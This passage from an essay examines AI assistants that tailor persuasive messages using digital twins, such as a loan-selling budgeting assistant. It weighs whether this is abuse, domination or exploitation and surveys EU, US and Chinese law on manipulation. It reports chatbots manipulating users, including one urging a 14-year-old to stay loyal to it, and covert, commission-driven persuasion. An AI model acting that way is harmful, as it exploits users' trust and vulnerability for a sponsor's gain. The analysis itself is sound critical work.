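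Farrell's definition of abuse as love without trust also turned out to be too broad. She posted part of the essay on the blog Crooked Timber as *This is your phone on feminism* (2019), and in the comments she passed on her mother's objection that people can love someone and never trust him to turn up on time, without any abuse. Farrell then suggested that the person who causes the distrust must also use it as a weapon. That excludes the unpunctual friend, but it means that love without trust is no longer enough to make a relationship abusive.

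The human rights barrister Susie Alegre makes the most direct comparison with domestic abuse in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (2024), where she likens companion chatbots to "corporate coercive control". Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour, such as isolating and monitoring a partner, that gives one person power over another's daily life. One chatbot told a 14-year-old boy to stay loyal to it and not to entertain other women's interest in him. He took his own life, and his mother sued the company behind the platform. Another chatbot told a married journalist that he didn't love his wife. A controlling partner might say such things. But Alegre's examples are a handful of conversations, and she gives no evidence that the companies trained their chatbots to isolate people.

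### An argument in six steps

Neither Farrell nor Alegre wrote about response models or simulated trials. For the loan company, the argument would go like this:

1. The company constantly watches the woman.
2. It knows from millions of other people what moves someone like her.
3. She can't see its trials, and she can't watch the company back.
4. It serves interests other than hers.
5. Leaving would cost her a lot.
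6. A relationship with these features is abusive, even if it hasn't harmed her yet.

If all of this is true, the company is abusing the woman before it has sold her anything. Every step of the argument except the last is a factual claim that may be true of one operator and false of another.

"Constantly" is too strong for a budgeting assistant, which learns only what she types and when. But it can keep what she says for much longer than a person would remember it. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* that AI agents can store and analyse huge amounts of information indefinitely, and that technology companies may have access to it. They also cite early research suggesting that people may tell AI agents more than they would tell another person. By November, the woman may have forgotten a worry she typed in March, but the company could still use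 it to choose its wording.

The company might reply that no human reads her messages. Register and colleagues note that some philosophers think a machine's recording of someone is not in itself a loss of privacy, though it can still hurt her if, for example, an algorithm uses it to refuse her a mortgage. Benn and Lazar (2021) set a stricter standard in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*. They think a person lacks proper authority over her own life if someone else could observe nearly all of it whenever they chose. Recordings that nobody could combine would be a less serious intrusion. By that standard, a detailed digital twin is worrying, because building one means combining the records.

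### How the company differs from a perceptive friend

A close friend can also predict how the woman will take a message. He may know that she says yes to almost anything when she is tired. Few people find this sinister, partly because she was there while he learned it and knows as much about him. If he starts to use this knowledge against her, she has years of experience to judge him by, and she can stop confiding in him.

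The company learned mostly from people the user has never met and needs only enough clues to tell which of them she resembles, so keeping quiet protects her less. But learning from strangers can't be wrong in itself. A doctor with thirty years' experience may guess within a minute what a new patient is afraid to mention, and the patient is better off for it. Benn and Lazar likewise see nothing wrong with drawing a justified conclusion from information that one properly has. How someone then uses the conclusion may be wrong, and a doctor's professional duties limit how she uses hers.

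A better reason for concern is that the woman can't learn about the company. *AI and My Values* (2026) examines how people view an AI's ability to pick up their values from casual conversation. Participants could see the AI's reasoning, but they still couldn't tell whether its explanations served them or some hidden objective. According to the study, the AI also "risks nothing in the exchange", whereas two friends can both get hurt. The woman can get to know the assistant's habits, but the next update may change them.

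Scale also reduces the consequences of betraying someone. A man caught deceiving one of his five close friends loses a fifth of his friends, while a company caught deceiving one of its million users loses a millionth of its users. Bad publicity could do the company far more harm, so it has more to fear from a journalist than from the user it deceived. But if the assistant behaves differently with each user, a journalist who tries it may find nothing to report.

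### Does a simulated trial wrong anyone?

The company tests 200 messages on a model, and the woman hears only the winner. If everything in that message is true and the loan is a good one for her, it isn't obvious that the company has done anything wrong by running the trials.

People often run trials like this in their heads. A man who has bad news for his sister may think of several ways to begin, imagine how she would take each, and choose the gentlest. He doesn't ask her permission, and she would probably be grateful if she knew.

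An act can wrong someone who never finds out about it and comes to no harm. Benn and Lazar give the example of cutting off some of a sleeping person's hair, without her consent, for other people's benefit. This is wrong however small the effect, because it is her body. They use the example to argue that a person also has a right to withdraw from observation.

The comparison fits the collection of her data better than it fits the trials. A digital twin isn't part of her body, and Benn and Lazar regard the data a person produces by using someone else's service as the joint product of the user and the service. They deny that she automatically has sole control over it, unless it is sensitive in itself. So on their principles, the company may well wrong her by recording so much of her life, but it is hard to see how testing messages on the twin would be a further wrong of the same kind.

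Simulated trials also avoid the most obvious objection to the Reddit experiment, which is that its researchers tested arguments on people who hadn't agreed to take part. But if the company then sends the woman the message, records her reply and uses it to improve the next round, it is experimenting on her too.

The woman's consent to the trials would probably depend on what the company is looking for. The sister is grateful because her brother wanted the gentlest way to tell her. She would feel differently if he had been looking for the words most likely to make her lend him money. The woman might likewise agree to a search for the clearest explanation of the loan but refuse a search for the message most likely to get her signature. Benn and Lazar think influence can be wrong when it conceals a fact that would make it less effective if revealed, and the purpose of the search looks like such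 a fact.

A true message also protects the person less than it seems to. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even if every disclosed fact is true. If eight facts bear on the loan, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to select from them, from none to all eight, and each gives a true message. A search for the selection that gets the most acceptances will tend to leave out the credit union's lower rate.

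If the winning message contains everything she needs to know, and the search affected only its order and tone, she has little reason to object to the message itself. She could still object that she can't tell which kind of search produced it. That is a complaint about the company's secrecy, and the company could largely address it by publishing the purpose of the search.

### Conflicting interests and the cost of leaving

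Every business serves interests other than its customers'. A baker wants money, but his customers can taste the bread, so he usually has to bake well to get it. The argument needs the stronger premise that the company's interests conflict with the woman's and that she can't tell when.

Such conflicts are easy to find in companion apps. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness that their apps claim to relieve. The more dependent a user becomes, the more data and revenue she brings in. Muldoon and Parke exclude general-purpose language models from their argument because the developers of those models have markedly different financial incentives. The loan assistant is a general assistant, but it has its own conflict because the lender pays for each loan, including those that a credit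 union would have made more cheaply.

The conflict is more dangerous if she thinks of the assistant as a friend. Schneier warned in *AI and Trust* that people would mistake AI services for friends and that the companies behind them would take advantage of the mistake. Erickson (2026) develops this idea in *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, which describes users trusting an AI agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals that conflict with theirs. The possible harms include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. Erickson treats trust as a source of unequal power, so the same hidden sales goal gives a company more power over a user who trusts its assistant.

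But people may not treat chatbots as friends. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), researchers who observed and interviewed users found that they weighed what a tool would let them do against the harm a mistake might do, rather than deciding whether to trust it. This is sensible, but it mainly protects people from errors. The woman might carefully check the assistant's sums without ever wondering who pays for its advice.

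She could leave by switching to another assistant or a spreadsheet, though leaving may be much harder for someone attached to an AI companion. Leaving also doesn't undo what the company has learned from everyone else. If the company's response model uses a million people's records and she withdraws hers, the margin of error in the model's estimates grows by about one part in two million.

Benn and Lazar use this to question whether consent to data collection counts for much. They cite an estimate that a predictive model may need data from as few as a fifth of the people it makes predictions about. Suppose a fifth of a service's users share their behaviour freely, perhaps for a small reward. The other users can share as little as possible, but the model will still predict their behaviour about as well, and they miss the reward. They can protect themselves effectively only by not using the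 service. Benn and Lazar argue that if users can't reasonably avoid the service, their consent doesn't make the collection permissible. This argument is persuasive about the internet as a whole, which few people can do without, but less so about one budgeting app.

### Unequal power without harm

Even if all the factual claims were true, they wouldn't be enough to make the relationship abusive. Hardly anyone would call a bank's fraud-detection system abusive, for example, even though it monitors every card payment and was trained on data from millions of other customers. The bank also keeps the rules secret, protects its own money as well as the customer's, and knows that switching banks is a nuisance.

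Unlike the loan company, the bank isn't trying to change what its customers want to buy, and a customer can complain to a regulator if the bank blocks her card without good reason. So the argument needs two more premises, that the loan company uses what it knows to steer the woman's decisions and that it doesn't have to answer to anyone for how it does so.

With these additions, the relationship in the argument is close to what political philosophers call domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her life as he pleases, whether or not he uses it. In the standard example, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order. Domination fits the idea that a relationship can be wrong before it has done any harm.

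Abuse, on the other hand, is something people do. A husband who reads his wife's messages every night is abusing her even if he never acts on what he reads, but a husband who knows her password and has never used it is not. The loan company does read, or at least process, everything the woman writes to it. She knows this and has agreed to it, although her agreement may not count for much. "Domination" is therefore a more accurate charge than "abuse" against a company that hasn't yet misused what it knows.

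### Wrongs to one person and wrongs to many

Benn and Lazar distinguish two kinds of objection to this influence. Interactional objections concern what a company does to a particular person, while structural ones concern how all such dealings together distribute power, knowledge and resources. They examine complaints about privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and find the structural version more convincing each time.

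Benn and Lazar define exploitation as deliberately using a significant imbalance in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other side would never accept from a more equal position. A tow-truck driver who charges ten times the normal price in a blizzard exploits the stranded motorist, even though she agrees to pay and is better off than if he had driven past. So the loan company can't defend itself just by saying that its users agreed to hand over their data and got a free assistant in return.

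They still doubt that a single user can say this about her data, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. They imagine millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, with many copies of every piece. A collector buys a full set without telling the sellers what it is worth, then spends a fortune putting it together. No seller has lost much. But users as a group have a stronger complaint, because together they made something extremely valuable and the companies alone decide what to do with it.

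This analysis covers the price of the data but not the price of the loan. If the company can tell that the woman's job depends on her car and that she has nobody else to ask, it can charge her more or push her towards worse terms. She would then have much the same personal complaint as the motorist in the blizzard.

Benn and Lazar treat manipulation in a similar way. Any one targeted message has a small chance of changing what a person does, but messages to millions of people can shift the behaviour of a group. They call this "stochastic manipulation". They think it gives a few companies a troubling amount of power but doesn't seriously wrong the individuals affected, because an attempt to manipulate someone is less disrespectful if it is unlikely to work.

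Benn and Lazar argue that a manipulator wrongs someone more seriously the likelier the attempt was to succeed. In outline, they imagine someone who tries a trick on 25 people, knowing that it will probably fail with each of them, and succeeds with one. If that person has as serious a complaint as the victim of a trick that was almost certain to work, and if a failed attempt is nearly as wrong as a successful one, then the other 24 must also have nearly as serious a complaint, which Benn and Lazar find implausible.

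Tailoring makes this less reassuring for individuals. If hidden influence produces 1,000 extra loans among a million users and affects them all equally, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking out a loan because of it. But if the same 1,000 loans are concentrated among 5,000 people whose responses the system can easily predict, each of them has a 20 per cent chance. By Benn and Lazar's own principle, the company wrongs these people much more seriously.

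### The power to rewrite a companion

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, finds a structural problem inside a single relationship. A companion app encourages its user to expect the commitment and care of a friend or partner. Lange argues that such expectations make sense only under three conditions:

- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from that party, and not from an outsider's specifications.
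- **Non-control:** no outsider can decide alone how either party behaves towards the other.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace or remake either party while the relationship officially continues.

Companion apps fail all three, because the company can change the companion whenever it likes. In February 2023, Luka removed sexually explicit role-play from its companion app Replika, and users found that companions they had known for months or years had become "cold" and "distant". They could complain to the companion, but the company had made the change, and it was not part of the conversation.

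Lange thinks that telling users about the company's control doesn't solve the problem. He compares it to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and gives Christian the words to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his, or hold Cyrano to them by speaking to Christian.

Parents who hire a nanny have power over her relationship with their child, but less than this. They can set her hours and dismiss her, but they can't change her temperament overnight. If they want a different temperament, they have to hire someone else, and the child will know that the nanny has gone.

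Lange concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong for a company to design a product that encourages these expectations while keeping the power to rewrite the companion. This holds even if the company means well and no update ever hurts anyone. A financial firm would do something similar if it trained its advisers to become clients' trusted confidants while reserving the right to replace them at any time. Even if the firm compensated the clients fairly, it would still have led them to rely on something it was never in a position to promise.

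Lange's argument is the best support for the idea that a relationship can be wrong before it has done harm, though he doesn't call this wrong abuse, and he distinguishes it from domination. A company with the same power over a system that encouraged no such expectations would dominate users without committing the wrong he describes. A companion that runs on the user's own computer, under her control, wouldn't raise the problem either, even if it were extremely persuasive.

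A budgeting assistant mostly falls outside the argument too, as long as nobody expects it to be a friend. But Lange thinks a weaker version applies to general assistants if the company can foresee that people will confide in them and lets it happen. Santa Clara University's *The flip side of interacting for too long with a chatbot* reports that when OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5, some users grieved for what they considered their "only friend", and OpenAI temporarily brought the old model back. By Lange's account, even a welcome reversal like this is another use of the same one-sided power.

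### Intent, trivialisation and benefits

One objection is that abuse requires an abuser, and perhaps nobody at the loan company wishes the woman harm. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, argue that companies are morally responsible when use of their chatbots leads to harm, even though they can't perfectly control what the chatbots write. The companies keep some control after release and can monitor how people use the product.

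A company that blames its algorithm may still be responsible for the harm it causes, but responsibility for harm isn't the same as abuse. A landlord who neglects a boiler is responsible if the fumes poison his tenant, but few people would say that he abused her. Abuse may not require intent, since people speak of institutional abuse in care homes, where bad routines may do more damage than any one cruel person. But the residents of such a home have actually been mistreated, so the example gives little support for calling a relationship abusive before anyone has been mistreated.

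Calling the relationship abusive may also trivialise violence between partners. One reader of Farrell's blog post, who had feared for her life in a relationship, asked, "Are you afraid of your phone?" Farrell apologised and agreed that most people aren't. She explained that she had been thinking partly of Mexican activists who lost their sense of security after being targeted with phone spyware.

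Another reader replied that abuse comes in degrees, and that manipulation and breaches of confidence count as abuse even if nobody's life is in danger. The first reader later wrote that she probably wouldn't make her comment again, because most people could use the analogy even though she couldn't. The second reader is right about degrees, but the word "abuse" gets much of its force from the severe cases. Applying it to every intrusive phone makes it less useful to someone trying to work out whether her husband's behaviour is normal. Terms such as "domination" and "exploitation" describe the company's conduct more precisely, without making "abuse" less useful.

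A third reader pointed out that phones bring their owners enormous benefits, whereas an abuser gets more out of a relationship than his partner does. Tailoring can benefit people too, as when a tutor adapts to a student to help her learn. Han and colleagues used digital twins to pick messages about giving up smoking, and people rated these more helpful than random ones. Benefits don't rule out abuse, since violent partners can be generous. But a helpful stop-smoking app may watch its user closely, learn from thousands of others and test messages on a model of her, so these practices can't by themselves make a relationship abusive.

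Unlike the borrower, the smoker chose the goal. She wants to quit, so she has reason to welcome a search for the message most likely to make her do it. This suggests that a helpful app would become objectionable if the developer used it for a different goal. If a maker of nicotine gum paid for the app, for example, the developer might prefer a message that kept her chewing gum for years to one that helped her quit in a month, and she might not notice any difference in tone.

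### Does the argument need persuasion to work?

Some versions of the argument, such as the complaint that the company changes the woman's decisions by knowing her so well, depend on the persuasion working. Personal data added less than half a point to persuasion in the largest experiment, and eight weeks of stealth persuasion hardly influenced anyone. Benn and Lazar were sceptical in 2021, noting that online advertising had only small effects on individuals and that people seem harder to sway when more is at stake, as with an unsecured loan. Their evidence comes from advertisements, though, and a conversation with an assistant can be much more persuasive. The complaint is weak for the average user but could still be strong for the few people whom a system profiles accurately.

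Other versions of the argument don't depend on persuasion succeeding. The writer Cory Doctorow has argued that monopoly, rather than mind control, is the real problem with the big technology companies. A company that controls what people see doesn't have to be good at changing their minds. Benn and Lazar make the related point that the big companies arguably dominate the advertising market because people go to them by default to search or pass the time, and that advertisers would still need these companies if the companies stopped using personal data altogether. McKenna has a similar worry about the few companies that can build AI persuaders.

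Showing that tailoring has only weak effects does not answer this complaint or Lange's, since Luka changed people's companions without persuading them of anything. But a complaint about unequal power alone is not a specific reason to object to tailoring. It would apply to a monopoly that knew nothing about its users, and it might not apply to a small company with superb digital twins and many competitors. Someone who wants to restrict simulated trials has to show that they add to the company's power, which depends partly on how well the trials work.

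Benn and Lazar think it is objectionable in itself that outsiders can't easily find out how well these systems work. They imagine that something in the water may be putting people under someone else's control, and that the only company able to test for it keeps the results private. This secrecy would be wrong even if the water turned out to be clean. They add that the mere belief that people are being influenced can do damage. Citizens who suspect that someone else controls their opponents have little reason to argue with them in good faith. Critics who exaggerate the power of tailored persuasion may therefore add to the problem.

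The complaints also call for different remedies, which may conflict. If monopoly is the problem, it makes sense to break up the largest companies. Benn and Lazar suspect that this would make the other problems harder to solve, because only large companies can currently enforce common standards on their platforms, and fierce competition could push companies to lower their standards. They are just as uneasy about giving the same power to governments. A lender with ten rivals would have less power over the woman with the broken car, because she could easily go elsewhere, but that would also give it more reason to use everything it knew about her before she left.

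## Legal limits on personalised manipulation

If the woman leaves, she can ask the company to erase the data it holds on her. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives her that right in most such cases, and several American states have similar laws. The company would then have to delete her conversations and her digital twin. It would usually keep the response model, because it trained that model on data from a million people.

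### Collecting the data

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful, so a model that the company trained while it had her permission can stay. Retraining it without her would change almost nothing, and even a mass withdrawal does less than one might expect. If a randomly chosen share q of users delete their records, the error in the model's estimates grows by a factor of

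1 / √(1 − q)

Suppose a company estimates from 10,000 earlier users that about 5 per cent of people similar to a customer accept an offer phrased a certain way. The standard error of that estimate is 0.22 percentage points. It rises to 0.31 points if half of those users delete their records, and to 0.69 if nine tenths do. Even then, the company could still tell this phrasing from one that 8 per cent accept. In practice, withdrawals aren't random, and if people who guard their privacy also react differently to sales talk, the model will get worse at predicting how those people respond.

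When the woman opens a new account, the system can match her to similar people again from a few habits. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data law overlooks this kind of inference. It treats data as a matter between one person and one company, she argues, although companies collect data largely to relate people to one another.

Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum, which had misled its users, delete face-recognition models built with their photos. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that those regulators can order a company to erase a model if it used personal data unlawfully to develop it. Neither power helps against a company that got valid consent from everyone.

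### Profiling the target

Most limits on profiling depend on the type of data or the person's age. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or politics, and from showing minors any ads based on profiling. Sensitive data doesn't include being tired or short of money. The ban also may not cover a budgeting assistant, which might not count as an online platform because it doesn't publish its users' posts.

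The EU is much stricter about political advertising. Its regulation, which has applied since October 2025, bans online political ads from using profiling based on sensitive data or targeting people more than a year below voting age. For other targeting with personal data, the operator must have collected the data from the person herself and obtained her explicit consent to use it for political ads. This rules out using dossiers compiled from the open web. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply. The rules may also cover a company that secretly instructs its assistant to argue about a pending law, but a regulator would first have to discover the instruction.

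The GDPR gives the loan company's user one strong right, which is to object at any time to the use of her data for direct marketing, including profiling. If she objects, the company must stop. A digital twin that predicts how she will react to a sales message is plainly a profile, so the right covers it, but she has to know or suspect that the twin exists before she can object to it.

State privacy laws in the US often let people opt out of targeted advertising. Most define it as advertising that uses a person's activity on other companies' websites, which leaves out what the person told the assistant directly. China gives people a right to refuse personalised marketing, and its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let users delete the tags a service has attached to them. Deletion works for a tag such as "needs money", but not for a list of 72 numbers that nobody can interpret, or for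 a model that has learned that people who like red are easier to influence, as Williams and colleagues' model did.

### Testing the messages

Hardly any law deals with the trials a company runs to learn what persuades people. American rules on research with human subjects apply mainly to federally funded research, so a company can usually test sales messages on its own users without an ethics review. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer tried to change this with the DETOUR Act, first introduced in 2019. It would have required large online services to get users' informed consent before dividing them into groups for psychological experiments, and to set up independent review boards. Congress never passed it. Even if it had, a company could have run its trials on a digital twin, a simulation of a user, without putting any users into groups.

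European law indirectly covers testing messages on a digital twin, a model of how a particular person responds, because this involves processing personal data. That person can ask the company for a copy of the data about them, which arguably includes the scores that predict their reactions. The company might refuse, citing trade secrets.

The EU also asks the makers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, one of four major risks listed in its general-purpose AI code of practice. Companies can follow this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes personalised targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. But the code addresses the makers of the largest models and focuses on risks to large populations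 and high-stakes decision-makers. A lender's partner that fine-tunes a small open model isn't covered, although a reward model can make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one.

### Delivering the message in Europe

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and has applied since February 2025. Point (a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. The table applies its conditions, as interpreted in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, to the loan offer:

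| Condition | The Commission's interpretation | The loan offer |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | This can include tailoring highly persuasive messages to personal data. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. | Probably yes if the message wins by catching her tired and frightened, probably no if it wins by being clear |
| It appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision | An informed decision requires knowing the options and their risks. | Arguable, since the message leaves out the credit union |
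| She takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | A likely effect is enough. | Hard to show for one person |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Severity, duration and the person's vulnerability all matter. | Usually no, unless the debt gets out of hand |

The company can't defend itself by saying that nobody told the system to look for frightened people. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get better feedback in training. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

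Causation is harder to establish. In the earlier example, covert tailoring added 1,000 loans to the 50,000 people would have taken out anyway. Only about 2 per cent of the borrowers signed because of it, so any one borrower would struggle to prove that she did. But suppose all 1,000 extra loans came from 5,000 highly predictable people, who would otherwise have taken out 250. In that group, 80 per cent of the borrowers signed because of the tailoring. When manipulation is very personalised, the Commission allows authorities to judge its effect on specific individuals rather than on an average person. Only the company knows who the 5,000 are, but a regulator who could identify them would have a good case.

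The harm condition excludes most ordinary cases. If the woman borrows €1,000 for a year at 20 per cent interest instead of the credit union's 10, she pays about €57 more. Few people would call that significant harm. If a million people each lost €57, the total would be €57 million. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also requires the effect on each individual to be significant.

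Point (b) of Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". It also requires significant harm, but the person's ability to make an informed decision need not be impaired. The Commission's guidelines include an example similar to the loan, in which an algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. Point (b) would cover the woman if she were already over-indebted or had just lost her job. A broken car probably isn't enough, and the Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely.

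A response model can predict that a person is easy to sell to without any record that she is poor. Under the guidelines, targeting by a close proxy for poverty can count as exploitation, but targeting by loosely related facts, such as which phone a person owns, does not. A model that combines hundreds of such facts could pick out much the same people as a close proxy would. A company has to correct a system that it knows is discriminating unlawfully against poor people and is likely to cause them significant harm, which gives it some reason not to check.

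A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

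The EU can ban an AI practice without requiring proof of harm. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The text that Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* doesn't require anyone to show significant harm. A similar ban on using people's distress to sell them things without their consent would cover the loan company. But it would be much harder to enforce, because a message that exploits distress is harder to recognise than an intimate image and may look like an ordinary sales pitch.

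#### Consumer law

EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm, so it is a better tool than the AI Act for a loss of €57. Even true statements can be misleading if a company presents them in a way that distorts the customer's decision. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, also requires lenders and brokers to tell people when an offer was personalised through automated processing of their data. The loan company might reply that it offers everyone the same loan and personalises only the wording.

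The European Commission proposed stronger rules on 11 November 2026. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the main directive on unfair selling with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would prohibit any business from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for some breaches that affect many countries. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after they entered into force.

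The proposal is weaker on tailoring. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the article on advertising, which covers only minors and sensitive data. Another article would ban harmful personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people, but only if the business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer belongs to either group. The business would not have to collect more data to find out. A company whose model sets higher prices for vulnerable people without labelling them as vulnerable could say that it didn't know.

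Critics disagree about whether the proposal asks too much of companies or too little. Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately test and profit from. For addictive features, for example, it mostly requires an off switch. She points out that exhaustion or financial pressure can make someone temporarily vulnerable. The computer industry's trade association objects that the proposal duplicates existing law, as the title of Peters (2026), *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, indicates.

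The most relevant provision covers AI agents that can make contracts for people. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent must disclose this and get the customer's confirmation, even if the customer has told it to act alone. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, likens this to a duty of loyalty. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy things without asking, while one funded by commissions would need confirmation each time. The provision doesn't apply to financial services, so it wouldn't cover the loan assistant, although the rule would suit that case well.

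### The United States and China

The FTC can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC said in a 1980 policy statement that a small harm to many people can be substantial. A million losses of €57 would therefore count as substantial injury in the United States, even if no single loss was significant enough for the AI Act. The woman also can't reasonably avoid a trial that she can't see. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this general power.

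American consumer finance law comes even closer to the loan case. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans "abusive" practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in her interests. An assistant that helps with her budget while earning a commission on her loan could well be doing this, even if everything it tells her is true. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the states enforce this ban, but the Bureau has cut back its work drastically since 2025.

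States mostly wrote their laws on companion chatbots after reports of suicides, and the laws focus on crises and on reminding users that they are talking to a machine. New York's law has required such reminders since November 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and lets people sue if a breach harms them. It exempts bots used only for customer service. Neither law would stop a company from using a companion chatbot to sell loans. A 2025 Utah law directly bans tailoring, but only for mental health chatbots. Companies may not use what a user types to choose which ads to show her or how to present them.

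A broader American ban might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Vermont once barred drug companies from using records of a doctor's prescriptions for marketing unless the doctor agreed. Sales representatives had used the records to adapt their pitches to each doctor. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. It held that a state can't suppress truthful speech out of fear that it will persuade people to make bad decisions.

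The loan company could rely on this ruling, but the defence has weaknesses. Misleading commercial speech has no protection, and the Court suggested that it might have been more willing to uphold a broader privacy law that did not single out marketing. Courts have also not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the judge in the lawsuit over the 14-year-old boy's death declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech. Political persuasion gets stronger protection than advertising, so a company that secretly used its assistant to argue against basic income would probably be harder to stop than one that used it to sell loans.

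Disclosure requirements have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. New York makes businesses tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and a federal judge rejected a free-speech challenge to this rule in October 2025.

China faces no such obstacle. In draft rules on human-like AI services from December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed banning providers from using algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to get users to make unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make psychological control or addiction a design goal, and would need separate consent to train models on users' conversations. The draft contains no test of significant harm, so it would apply to the loan offer more easily than the AI Act does if the assistant counted as human-like. But such rules restrain companies and not the state, which is the operator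 that many people in China have most reason to fear. (The AI Act has a gap of this kind too, since it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.)

### A duty of loyalty

All these rules require someone to prove something about a message or its effects. A duty of loyalty would instead restrict what the company may try to achieve.

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect sensitive information from people who have to trust them should owe those people fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of a person who depends on them, though Balkin thought the companies' duties should be narrower. He also saw this as an answer to the free-speech objection to limiting how companies use personal information. A company that owed its users loyalty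 couldn't claim a constitutional right to use their information against them, just as a lawyer can't with a client's secrets.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) proposes that companies should not process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Under this duty, whether the loan company was in breach would depend on the purpose of its search. Searching for the message that gets the most signatures would be a breach, even if the chosen message was true and the woman suffered no harm.

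Courts don't readily impose a duty of loyalty without legislation. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who had secretly received commissions from lenders owed no such duty to three people who bought cars on credit, because everyone in the deal was pursuing their own interests. One buyer still won under a statute on unfair credit relationships, partly because the commission was 55 per cent of the total cost of his credit. The case for imposing the duty is stronger for an AI assistant that presents itself as the user's helper than for a car dealer, but a legislature would probably have to create it.

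Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. A doctor may sometimes be tempted to put money first, but an advertising platform makes most of its money from conduct that a duty of loyalty to users would forbid. Either the duty would destroy this business model, or courts would weaken the duty until it prevented only the worst betrayals. They also warned that the duty might make the companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from breaking them up or restricting targeted ads.

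Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law while they pursue profits, so a legal duty to users would come first. That answers the point about shareholders but not the one about the business model. A strict duty would probably end commissions for the loan assistant. Someone who thinks the commission is the problem can accept this, but then banning commissions would be simpler than having courts work out what loyalty requires. The duty is more useful for conflicts that legislators haven't thought of.

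### Agents that adjust to a person's reactions

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, wants the law to target the process of persuasion. In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), he describes a conversational agent that works like a control system. It pursues a sponsor's goal, measures how the person reacts, and changes its tactics until the person gives in. He proposes banning or strictly limiting this feedback loop, and requiring agents to disclose when they begin promoting something for a third party.

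The rule would cover the chatbot in Wei and colleagues' experiment that secretly read people's heart rates and pupils. It is harder to apply to words, because good conversation partners respond to what the other person says, as a tutor does when a student is confused. The law would need to distinguish between adjusting to help someone with a goal she chose and adjusting to reach a sponsor's goal, which is again a question of loyalty.

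The loan company could also evade the ban by running its search beforehand on simulated reactions, so that the assistant never adjusts to her reaction during the conversation. The rule would have to cover simulated reactions as well as measured ones to prevent this.

### Records that auditors can check

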